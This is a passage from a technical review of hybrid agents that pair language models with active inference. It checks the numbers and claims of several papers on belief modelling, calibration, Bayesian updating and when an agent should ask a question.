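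- D holds starting assumptions, such as that most of these puzzles involve geometric transformations.

The agent stores what it knows in four kinds of memory. "Genetic" memory is the language model itself, and replacing it creates a new generation of agents. Working memory is the text in the prompt, where evidence builds up during a task. Episodic memory is a searchable record of past observations, actions and outcomes, which the agent uses to refine A and B. Procedural memory is code, prompt templates and other tools that agents can share.

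The agent judges how well it understands its situation by working out its variational free energy in words, in two ways. First it weighs complexity against accuracy, as in the formula used for the assistant's belief about the user. Then it considers how far its belief is from the correct posterior and how well its model explains the observation overall. It also assesses policies in two ways, first by information gain and pragmatic value, then by ambiguity and risk. The two formulas in each pair are mathematically equivalent, so the verbal assessments based on them should agree. If they don't, the agent keeps reasoning until they do.

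This could catch slips in reasoning, but not errors that both readings share. Suppose the assistant believes that replies are 90% reliable when they are really 60% reliable. Both formulas give a free energy of 0.693 nats for its 90–10 belief, so their agreement doesn't reveal the error. The same language model also produces both readings, so it can make them agree by adjusting the better one to fit the worse. Wen's wording could also cause confusion, because it describes complexity in terms of the computing budget. Under the formula, an agent that used a million tokens on a puzzle without changing its beliefs would have a complexity of zero.

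Wen's full system is a hierarchy of many such agents, with human values at the top. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones. Each preference comes with a precision, which expresses how confident the higher agent is, so a precise preference works like a firm order and an imprecise one leaves room for judgement. Prediction errors go back up, and agents attend first to the inputs with the highest free energy. Once an agent has chosen a plan, it can carry it out itself, delegate it to an agent it has worked with before, or advertise the task to find new agents. It favours agents whose free energy has been low in the past. If all the candidates have high free energy, as they might on a new kind of puzzle, it may divide the work among several.

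The hierarchy can also grow. When an agent can't decide between plans because they all look about equally good, it creates specialists, for instance one for symmetry and another for colours. When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs. One problem is that an agent can have low free energy without being competent if it has been given only easy, predictable puzzles. The free energy scores would also have to be comparable between agents, which is doubtful when each agent arrives at its own score by verbal reasoning.

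Wen proposes a design but reports no experiments, and calls the work conceptual and its predictions hypothetical. Wen warns that reasoning in language may require too much computation and that coordination may become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. Wen also argues that the design would be inherently safer, but nobody has tested that claim on it.

### Checking the laboratory assistant's numbers

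Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, illustrates the design with a worked example in which a robotic laboratory assistant prepares an enzyme test that needs a pH of 7.4. The indicator unexpectedly turns yellow, which means the solution is acidic. The assistant's free energy jumps from 0.5 to 3.2, and its belief that the pH is below 7 rises to 0.94. It then picks the option with the lowest expected free energy, which is to measure the pH and add base carefully (0.2), rather than ask a human (0.4) or add base at once (0.6). It measures a pH of 6.2 and adds 6 microlitres of sodium hydroxide, which brings the pH to 7.38.

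An appendix gives more detail, so one can check the numbers. Before the indicator changed, the assistant gave a pH of 7.4 a probability of 0.85, and it expected a yellow indicator at that pH only about 1% of the time. Wen doesn't say what the other 0.15 was for. If all of it was for an acidic solution, and an acidic solution turns the indicator yellow 95% of the time, then

$$P(\text{pH} < 7 \mid \text{yellow}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.95}{0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.01} = 0.944$$

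The belief of 0.94 is therefore reasonable, given two assumptions that Wen leaves out. But later in the appendix, the earlier estimate for unexpected acidity is 5% of tests, and using 0.05 instead of 0.15 would lower the belief to 0.85.

The free energy of 3.2 does not follow from the assumptions that give 0.944. Under those assumptions, the probability of seeing yellow was 0.151, so the surprise was −ln 0.151 = 1.89 nats. That is also the free energy after the assistant has updated its belief correctly. Before the update, it would have been 3.92 nats. In bits, the two values would be 2.73 and 5.66, so a change of units doesn't explain the 3.2 either.

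The plans' scores do not follow from the paper's definition of expected free energy either. The appendix lists four plans, including one to discard the solution and start again, and rates each for information gain, preference alignment and risk. Its pseudocode defines expected free energy as the negative of the sum of information gain and preference alignment. The last column applies that definition.

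| Plan | Information gain | Preference alignment | Risk | Wen's score | Score by Wen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, then add base carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.85 |
| Ask a human | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.40 |
| Add base at once | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.80 |
| Discard and restart | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.60 |

The order is the same, but the scores differ. No weighting of the two terms, even with an added constant, reproduces all four of Wen's scores. Their even spacing suggests that they are ranks written as decimals.

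The ratings themselves also lack a source. Preference alignment is supposed to be an average log probability, which can't be above zero, yet all four values are positive. The preferences are five sentences with weights, such as 0.95 for keeping corrosive chemicals off the bench and the researcher, and 0.85 for finishing within 30 minutes. The weights add up to 4.25, so they don't form a probability distribution over outcomes.

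A designer could fix this by treating each sentence as a separate yes-or-no outcome. A spill would then carry a penalty of −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats, and avoiding one would carry a penalty of 0.05. If the risk column gave the chance of a spill, the expected penalties would be 0.20 for measuring first, 0.35 for asking a human and 0.93 for adding base immediately. These are real pragmatic values, but they cover only one of the five preferences, and the appendix does not specify which event its risk figures refer to. To calculate the information gain, the designer would also need a distribution over pH values and the probe's accuracy.

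The numbers are therefore mostly illustrative. Nothing in the example computes expected free energy, so it does not show that a language model minimizing expected free energy would choose to measure first. Measuring first is clearly sensible, and almost any method would recommend it. Wen presents the architecture as a high-level vision and leaves the details of calculating expected free energy to later research.

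### F-Explorer, a model of people browsing

Researchers have run simpler hybrids. One of them, F-Explorer, is meant to describe how people browse the web and uses a language model only to represent beliefs. It builds on WEB-FEP, an earlier model that Fukuchi designed in *A Bayesian Model of Confirmatory Exploration in Text-based Web Media* to explain why some people mostly read what they already agree with.

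Fukuchi first observed people on a simulated social network. One hundred participants read a news article about a controversial meeting between Donald Trump and the widow of former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. In each of ten rounds, they chose one of six hashtags, three from each side of the debate, and read eight posts under it. Then they rated their agreement again. Of the 94 who had not started exactly in the middle, 28 chose a hashtag from their own side at least eight times, and only two did so two times or fewer. Half of the 94 finished within five points of where they had started.

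WEB-FEP uses a language model only to convert each post and hashtag into a vector of 5,120 numbers. Fukuchi reduced each vector to a point on a plane, using people's judgements of which posts were similar. A simulated user's belief is a bell-shaped distribution over this plane. The user chooses a hashtag by adding its epistemic value, which is how far reading it would shift the belief, to its pragmatic value, which is how well it already fits the belief. WEB-FEP has no separate preferences (C), and simulated users prefer to read what they already believe, which builds in confirmation bias. A learning rate determines how strongly curiosity counteracts this bias.

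The simulated users' behaviour varied widely with the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, 86 of 100 ended with a stronger version of their initial opinion, while at 0.4 only three did and 48 switched sides. Half of the real users kept their initial opinion, the most common human outcome, but only 14 to 23 of 100 simulated users did so at each of the six learning rates for which Fukuchi reports opinion changes. A different mix of initial opinions might reduce this gap, since people who start at an extreme have little room to move further.

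*Free-Energy-Driven LLM Agent for Modeling Information Exploration in Web Media* introduced F-Explorer, which keeps the free-energy account of browsing but uses a language model as the belief module. The test used data from an earlier study on a simulated social network, very probably Fukuchi's, and the baseline was a reproduction of WEB-FEP with matching initial beliefs. For each model, the researchers tried 840 combinations of initial belief and learning rate and kept those that best explained the participants' choices. F-Explorer gave the actual sequences of choices a higher likelihood than the baseline did, and its top predictions more often included the hashtag a person chose. Its initial beliefs were also closer to the opinions participants reported at the start. The two models matched participants' final opinions about equally well.

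Choosing the best of 840 settings makes any model look better than it is. Guessing at random among six hashtags for ten rounds gives a total surprise of 17.9 nats. If the researchers chose settings separately for each participant, luck alone could lower that total by up to ln 840 = 6.7 nats. Both models had the same number of settings, so the comparison is still reasonably fair, but predictions for rounds left out of the fitting would be better evidence. The match with initial opinions is more convincing if, as seems likely, the fitting used only people's choices. F-Explorer shows no such advantage for final opinions, so the language model may have helped it represent what people initially believed better than how reading changed their beliefs.

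These results measure how well F-Explorer describes people. A good model of confirmation bias should make the same poor choices as the people it describes, so F-Explorer's success is not evidence that a language model's beliefs help an agent act well.

### A counsellor that models its client

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests PUMA, a hybrid that does have a task. It conducts motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state is the client's readiness to change, which has three stages: not considering change, considering it, and preparing for it. Separate language model modules infer the client's current stage, predict how different replies would change it and predict what the client would say. PUMA then picks the kind of reply with the lowest expected free energy, weighting the epistemic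 term at 0.4 and the pragmatic term at 0.6, and a language model writes the reply.

The clients were simulations, also run by a language model. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, PUMA brought 75.9% of them to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best rival method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.0% and 59.0%. Luo and colleagues then tested the Qwen3 version without expected free energy, without the prior belief, and without the predictions of the client's next stage. Its success rate fell to 62.1% each time. The drop from 75.9% to 62.1% is consistent with four fewer successes among 29 clients. This is some evidence that the parts help, but not enough to tell which matters most.

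Using an explicit belief, PUMA identified the client's current stage correctly in 68.9% of turns, only slightly more often than a simpler method, a language model with one long prompt (66.7%). The ratings of PUMA's replies are hard to trust, because the judge was another language model and rated them well above replies by human counsellors (4.37 versus 3.85 out of 5).

PUMA also changes the epistemic term to score only the uncertainty that remains after the client replies, rather than the information gained. Luo and colleagues argue that the uncertainty beforehand hardly differs between actions. But PUMA assumes that actions change the client's state, so they may also change how predictable that state is. Suppose one reply from the counsellor leads to a predictable reaction, with an uncertainty of 0.10 nats both before and after the client responds. With another reply, the client's response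 reduces the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. The counsellor gains 0.36 nats of information from the second and none from the first, but PUMA's epistemic term favours the first because less uncertainty remains. In such cases, the term rewards making the client predictable rather than learning about the client.

### Agents and robots with some of the parts

Other recent systems keep an explicit belief but do not implement the rest of active inference. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent for simulated physical environments that stores its belief about its surroundings outside the language model and revises it after each observation. A small language model estimates how much each action would reveal, and the agent takes the most informative one. The agent therefore chooses actions for their epistemic value, but not their pragmatic value.

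*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tested the separate jobs more directly. It kept the language model agent the same and changed only the information available to it. One version could query a stored belief, which corresponds to knowing the current state. Another could check whether an action would work, which is part of the job of B. A third could do both, and it completed tasks more successfully and efficiently than the agent alone. The study does not present this as active inference, and the agent has no free energy to minimize. Its gains therefore come from the belief and the predictions, without scoring policies by expected free energy.

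In robotics, *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) describes a robot that can move to a new viewpoint, clear away an obstruction or ask a question when it lacks information. To find out whether a barrel holds something hazardous, for example, it drives up to the barrel, and a vision-language model answers a question about the camera image. A language model chooses these steps and replans as results come in. The robot seeks information much as an active inference agent would, but it relies on the language model, rather than a formula, to decide whether a closer look is worthwhile.

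Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025) did use such a formula in *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, with a purpose-built predictive model of a simulated robot's movements instead of a language model. The robot reached its goal later than one with a conventional controller, but by then it had a better model of its own dynamics. Slides from the Workshop on Cognitive Neurorobotics (2026) argue for bringing this kind of exploration to larger robot models. Their example is a recent model that can fold laundry reliably. According to the slides, when such a robot fails, it repeats the same action without exploring or revising its beliefs.

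## Can a language model's predictions serve as a generative model?

A hybrid agent that takes its A, B or D from a language model inherits the model's errors, and the formula for expected free energy does not correct them. The probabilities may not match how often things actually happen, or they may change with new evidence in ways that violate Bayes' rule. Separate judgments may contradict each other, and a prediction about an action may be right for one step but wrong by the third. Researchers have tested for all these failures, and current models do much better on some tests than on others.

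### How one wrong probability changes the plan

The assistant that delivers reports started with a 50–50 belief about which version the user wanted. Suppose instead that 70% of people who send this kind of message want the short version, but a language model's estimate is 95%. Everything else stays the same, including the 90% reliability of the user's reply.

If the assistant asks and then follows the reply, it succeeds 90% of the time, whatever it initially believed. If it delivers the short version without asking, its expected success rate is the probability it assigns to users wanting that version. The scores below are in nats, and lower is better.

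| Initial belief in "short" | Ask, then deliver | Deliver short, then wait | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 1.696 | 2.434 | Ask |
| 0.95 (from the language model) | 2.108 | 1.924 | Deliver at once |

With the language model's figure, the assistant delivers at once and expects to be right 95% of the time. It is right 70% of the time, and would have been right 90% of the time if it had asked first. As in the original example, the two plans gain equal information, so they differ only in their chance of success. Delivering at once therefore ranks higher when the initial belief exceeds 0.9, the reliability of the reply.

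The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. If the language model predicted 85% when the true probability was 50%, a 35-point error, the assistant would still ask. The error in the table is only 25 points, but it lowers the success rate by 20 points.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the term "belief loss" for the harm from acting on a wrong probability. They distinguish it from the harm from choosing an action that doesn't fit the probability the model reports. A hybrid agent that calculates its scores in ordinary code avoids the second kind of harm but not belief loss.

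Researchers gave models a table of past cases and asked separately for the probability of an outcome in a new case and for decisions with different penalties. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors if they could reason first. With five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors, mostly in their probability estimates. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action implied by the probabilities only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers supplied those probabilities. Explicit planning code would therefore help most with models that answer without reasoning. For models that reason, it would mainly remove errors in choosing actions, which were the smaller source of error.

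Some of the belief loss may have arisen because the models reasonably assumed a different rule for the cases than the researchers did. The researchers' rule depended only on how many features were present. Belief loss fell when they scored the answers against a rule in which the specific features mattered. In active inference terms, the models may have updated sensibly but with a different likelihood matrix (A).

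### Do the probabilities match frequencies?

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a good Brier score does not mean one can take the probabilities at face value. The score also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

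Language models have become good at forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the models' probabilities for football results broadly matched the actual frequencies. But these were averages over seven model versions, so individual models' errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

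Calibration can be much worse on less familiar questions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 0.5 every time.

A language model's probabilities can also be too low, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). As a result, these models also scored worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. A designer therefore can't fix calibration by lowering every estimate.

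In both studies, the models still ranked cases better than chance. About 71% of the time, a conjecture the model solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. With enough past results, a designer could keep the ranking but replace the model's estimates with observed success rates. The model solved only three of the 17 conjectures it had rated between 70% and 79%, so a designer could enter 0.18 for the next one in that range. But the sample is small, and the figure may not apply outside geometric analysis. Training may work better. In the scientific evidence study, training models with scores that reward accurate probabilities improved both calibration and discrimination, but only the improvement in calibration carried over to other scientific fields.

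### Does learning from a prompt follow Bayes' rule?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In 2021, Xie and colleagues argued that this is implicitly Bayesian inference. Training text comes from many kinds of source, and to predict the next token well, a network has to work out which kind it is probably reading. *Everything Is Prediction* expresses the idea in a formula, which for a finite number of sources z is

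$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\; p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The last factor is a belief about a hidden state, given the observations so far.

Suppose the training text contains records of coin flips, half from coins that land heads 70% of the time and half from coins that land heads 30% of the time. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% that the coin is the first kind, and hence a 64% chance of heads on the next flip. Any other prediction would have a higher loss on average. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer, even if it never represents the two kinds of coin separately. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes the more general point that the best predictor for a mixture of tasks is, on average, the one that adapts to each task fastest.

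This argument describes an ideal network predicting text like its training text. The network's prior for each source is how common that source was in the training text, which may be a poor prior for a particular agent's surroundings. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found roughly this pattern in language models, which broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires but often started from biased priors. This suggests that a hybrid agent should rely on a language model more for interpreting evidence than for D.

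Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a stricter test. Suppose a model is given 50 flips of a coin with unknown bias. It can predict the next flip immediately, or it can first generate many more flips and then predict the one after those. The generated flips contain no new evidence, so any one series may shift the prediction, but the shifts must cancel out on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner has it when the order of the observations doesn't matter.

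When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, many more fell outside it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used written descriptions of patients' symptoms and illnesses. Falck and colleagues note that even a small risk of error at each step accumulates over a long series.

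These results show that in-context learning was not exactly Bayesian in those models, which are now several generations old. They don't rule out that it usefully approximated Bayesian inference over short sequences.

The martingale property matters for an active inference agent because epistemic value depends on how each possible observation would change the agent's beliefs. In the original report example, the two possible replies are equally likely and would move the belief in "short" to 90% or 10%, which average to the initial 50%. Suppose a language model instead gave 90% after one reply and 30% after the other. The average would be 60%, as if planning to ask were evidence about the user. Epistemic value calculated from these numbers would no longer measure information. A designer can avoid this by having a program apply Bayes' rule to A and D, instead of asking the language model for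 each updated belief.

### Teaching a model to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested belief updating with a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It must infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After five rounds, an exact Bayesian program picked the right flight 81% of the time. The best of eight language models reached 58%, and people reached 47% on a subset of the users, while random guessing would get 33%. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round.

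The researchers then trained some copies of three small models to imitate an assistant that always knew the user's choice, and others to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the three models after the last round. All the training used flights, so the hotel and shopping results show how well the skill transferred.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
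|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Web shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

The model learns better from the Bayesian program's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from correct answers. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the assistant can't yet know, so it looks partly random to the model. With enough examples, the randomness would average out and leave the Bayesian prediction. The Bayesian program's recommendations are already based on that prediction, so the model probably needs fewer examples to learn it.

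When the users were human, and their choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences, the models trained on the exact program's guesses did better than the program itself. The program rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with a choice, so one careless choice can permanently eliminate the right set. Applying Bayes' rule exactly doesn't correct this, because the error is in the likelihood, A, which gives such mistakes zero probability.

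In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of one of these models, Gemma 2 9B. When they replaced these estimates with others, the model trained on Bayesian guesses usually changed its recommendation when the Bayesian program would have. The model trained on correct answers did little better than chance on this test.

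They also let a program choose the flight from the estimates inside each model, which amounts to a small hybrid agent. Agreement with the exact Bayesian choice rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, but from 69% to 78% for the one trained on correct answers. The separate decision code thus helped more with the model trained on correct answers, which had made poorer use of what it had inferred. The remaining errors came largely from the models' beliefs, as they did for the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested.

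### Do separate judgments agree?

The parts of a generative model must also be consistent with one another. If the assistant's D is 50–50 and replies are 90% reliable under its A, it must expect the reply "short" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If a language model supplied those figures but gave that reply a probability of 0.6 when asked directly, its judgments would be incoherent.

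Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this kind of check on seven current models. In one task, a model reads an inspection log and must judge which of three faults a machine has. Potash asked in separate conversations for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

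The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking several times and averaging would not remove them. On simple calculations where the prompt stated every probability, all the models were nearly coherent on average, though DeepSeek V4-Pro still contradicted itself on a few such problems. The worst contradictions arose when a model had to turn phrases such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims, as it would in most realistic tasks.

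Potash also asked the models about the effect of imposing an action, using tables of counts in which a third factor influenced both the action and the outcome. The models' answers nearly always agreed with their own calculations. But the comparison included only five such problems, and the tables supplied all the numbers, so this is weak evidence about actions in open-ended settings.

Coherent judgments can still be wrong. Measured in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its own calculations. But a large gap between the direct and calculated answers was a useful warning in every model. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as great when the gap was large as when the two answers nearly agreed. A hybrid agent could measure this gap without knowing the right answer, then gather more information or ask a person when it is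 large.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's decisions reflect the probabilities it states. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas (screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, and the stated probability was a fairly good measure of that number. This supports using stated probabilities as beliefs, at least for yes-or-no questions. But the beliefs changed as the models reasoned, so a designer who asks for a probability before the model reasons may get a different belief from the one that guides its final choice.

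### Do predicted consequences hold up?

A planner also needs B, which describes what each action will do. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal models with states, actions, transitions and observations. For nine simple games, they compared the results with reference models. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Structural agreement averaged 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

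In these games, the language models mostly added things that didn't belong. Claude Opus 5 produced a working model every time, but its average agreement was the lowest, at 0.171. In one game with two possible bids, it invented others and built a model with 101 states. An agent planning with this model might choose a bid that doesn't exist. In open-ended situations, most of the language models instead left out expected parts. The country named in the prompt also affected the result. For the same workplace scenario, Llama 3.3 produced a model with 8 states when the prompt named India and 16 when it named the United States.

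These scores probably understate how usable the models are. A situation can have several reasonable descriptions, and the comparison penalizes a model just for dividing states more finely than the reference does. The researchers had also turned reasoning off. They compared only the first three transitions and did not test whether the differences led to worse plans. Even so, a model that runs without errors may represent the wrong problem.

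An agent can do better if it checks its predictions by acting. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built an agent in which a language model predicts whether each proposed action will succeed. The agent then compares these predictions with what happened. The language model uses this record to write general rules, such as that making a certain item fails unless a table is nearby, and translates them into code. When a rule applies, it overrides the language model's prediction, without any change to the model's weights.

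WALL-E 2.0 was tested in Mars, a survival game that alters familiar facts, such as by making cows shoot arrows. Over successive rounds, the share of the language model's wrong predictions that the rules corrected rose from zero to 92.3%, and the average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. DreamerV3, a system that learned each world from scratch, reached 7.9 but needed a million steps, compared with 5,600 for WALL-E 2.0. These results suggest that a language model's prior knowledge is a good starting point for B and that experience can correct many of its errors.

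The 92.3% covers only predictions that were initially wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a rule overrode a correct one. The agent also did much worse when the game changed several kinds of fact at once. Its rules treat an action as either succeeding or failing, which in B means a probability of one or zero, so they can't represent an action that works 80% of the time.

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, went further and kept the whole world model in ordinary language, without using active inference. Their agent starts a game knowing only which actions are available. Before each move, a small language model describes what each action would lead to, and the agent picks the action with the most promising result. Every few games, the agent rewrites its account of the rules, and reinforcement learning also adjusts its weights. It reached success rates of 54% in Minesweeper, 84%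 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, a navigation game.

Without written rules, Wang and colleagues' agent hardly improved at Minesweeper, so the rules were important there. But the researchers measured success, not the accuracy of the agent's predictions, and the agent doesn't assign the probabilities needed to calculate epistemic value.

None of these experiments shows that a language model's predictions remain accurate over a long policy. WALL-E 2.0 checks one action at a time, and the agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* looks one step ahead. An active inference agent could keep its forecasts short and replan after every observation, which would stop errors from building up. But an agent with a short horizon can miss the benefit of gathering information early, as the assistant that delivers reports did.

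## Using expected free energy to steer a language model's prompts, questions and tools

In the second family of hybrid agents, the language model still writes the text, while a small active inference controller chooses what happens next, such as which prompt to use, whether to search the web or whether to ask the user a question. The controller models only the task or the language model's performance, rather than drawing a whole world model from the language model, so it may have few enough hidden states to calculate with exactly.

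### Prakki's controller for prompts and searches

Prakki (2024), in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*, built an early example. Its controller sits above a research agent made of several language models and tries out different prompts and searches. The controller's model has three sets of hidden states:

- the combination of prompts in use (33 possibilities)
- the current search (11 possibilities)
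- how much information the agent has (none, basic or detailed)

The controller receives seven kinds of observation. When it tries a prompt, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates the research agent's answer for accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. When it runs a search, GPT-4o-mini rates the results for relevance, usefulness and quality of sources. These six ratings go from 0 to 10, and the seventh observation is the level of information. Prakki set the preferences by hand to favour high ratings and detailed information. At first the controller's A array is uniform, so it contains no information about which prompts and searches get high ratings. The controller plans two steps ahead, and at each step it can change the prompt or run a search, but not both.

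The controller mostly ran searches for about the first 40 steps and mostly tested prompts after that. Prakki interprets this as a shift from exploration to exploitation that emerged from minimizing free energy, and attributes it partly to observations of a higher information level. But in the model Prakki specifies, the information level changes the same way whatever the controller does, so the strong preference for detailed information adds the same amount to every policy's score and can't favour searches over prompts. The shift more likely came from the ratings, or from what the controller expected to learn about its own arrays.

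By the end, the A array had clear patterns linking prompts to ratings, which Prakki presents as evidence of an accurate model. The learning rate makes this weak evidence. The controller starts with a count of 1 for each of the 11 possible ratings and adds 50 for each rating it observes. If the prompt is known, a single rating of 7 raises the predicted probability of another 7 from that prompt to 51/61, or 84%. Clear patterns would appear even if GPT-4o-mini's ratings were mostly noise.

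Prakki reports no comparison with a simpler method, such as trying every prompt a few times and keeping the best. The run shows that the parts can be connected and that the controller's behaviour changes with experience, but it doesn't show that the controller finds better prompts. Prakki also names the fixed list of prompts as a key limitation, since the controller can't add to the 33 it chooses from.

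### Deciding when to stop thinking

A reasoning model can keep working after it has solved a problem or stop before it has. An earlier method, s1, gives the model a fixed budget of thinking tokens. *Active Inference Control*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, replaces this budget with a controller that monitors the reasoning at each step. The controller can let the model continue, stop it once it has a confident solution, or intervene to correct a failing line of thought. Together, the model and controller were more accurate than s1 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

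This controller is a classifier that learns to decide from the language model's internal representations. It closes a loop around the model, but a classifier can do that without prior preferences or a separate value for information. Its success therefore supports monitoring a model's reasoning much more than it supports expected free energy. *ODAR* (2026) makes a coarser choice by estimating a query's difficulty and sending it to a fast or a slow agent. It then uses a free-energy criterion to select the answer.

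Some researchers use the name "active inference" more loosely still. In *An Active Inference Strategy for Prompting Reliable Responses from Large Language Models*, Shusterman, Waters and colleagues (2024) had one language model answer questions from patients with insomnia and a second one check and revise the answers. Experienced therapists rated responses to 100 questions without knowing who had written them, and often preferred the system's responses to good responses by therapists. The system's link to active inference is an analogy between its two models and the generative and corrective sides of human thought.

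### When a question is worth asking

Dutta and colleagues apply the theory much more directly, to an agent that lacks some of the information it needs. The agent could ask the user, look up a document or call a tool, but each of these costs tokens, time or the user's patience. Their controller repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a few ways to get information, along with the final actions it could take now.
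2. For each way of getting information, it predicts the possible answers and works out what it would believe after each one.
3. It scores each option by its expected free energy, including its cost.
4. If no option beats acting now, it acts. Otherwise it takes the best option, updates its belief and starts again.

Suppose a user asks the assistant for "the Denmark report", and the archive contains eight reports that fit equally well. The assistant's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It could ask whether the report is about shipping, which is true of two of the eight. If the user always answers correctly, there is a 1/4 chance that two reports remain and a 3/4 chance that six do. The expected remaining uncertainty is ¼ × log₂ 2 + ¾ × log₂ 6 = 2.189 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.811 bits on average. The table compares it with three other questions.

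| Question | Reports for which the answer is yes | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it from this year? | 4 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| Is it about shipping? | 2 | 2.189 | 0.811 |
| Is it the one from 3 March? | 1 | 2.456 | 0.544 |
| Is it about Denmark? | 8 | 3.000 | 0 |

Dutta and colleagues derive a simple rule for when to ask. A question *a* is worthwhile if

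$$I(a) > \lambda\, c(a)$$

where I is the information it should gain, c is its cost, and λ converts cost into information. If a question costs 24 tokens and λ is 0.03 bits per token, it has to gain more than 0.72 bits. The first two questions in the table pass and the other two don't. Among the questions that pass, the controller picks the one with the largest surplus.

This rule assumes that the agent has no preference among answers, and it doesn't account for what the information is for. If only two reports remain and they differ only in font, a question that tells them apart still gains a full bit and passes, even if the user would be happy with either.

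Dutta and colleagues therefore also give a rule based on consequences. The agent asks a question only if hearing the answer before acting would reduce its expected loss by more than the penalty for asking. When the reports differ only in font, the answer wouldn't reduce the expected loss, so the agent doesn't ask.

But the second rule can also fail, because the assistant considers only one question at a time. Suppose it must find the right report among the eight, and the user minds each question as much as a 15% risk of getting the wrong one. A guess is right 12.5% of the time. After one question that halves the list, a guess would be right 25% of the time. This gain of 12.5 points is smaller than the 15-point penalty for asking, so the assistant guesses at once. Yet three such questions would raise its chance of success to 100%, a gain of 87.5 points for a total penalty of 45. The information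 rule could avoid this mistake, because each question gains one bit, whether or not the answer is immediately useful.

### Seven models against an optimal player

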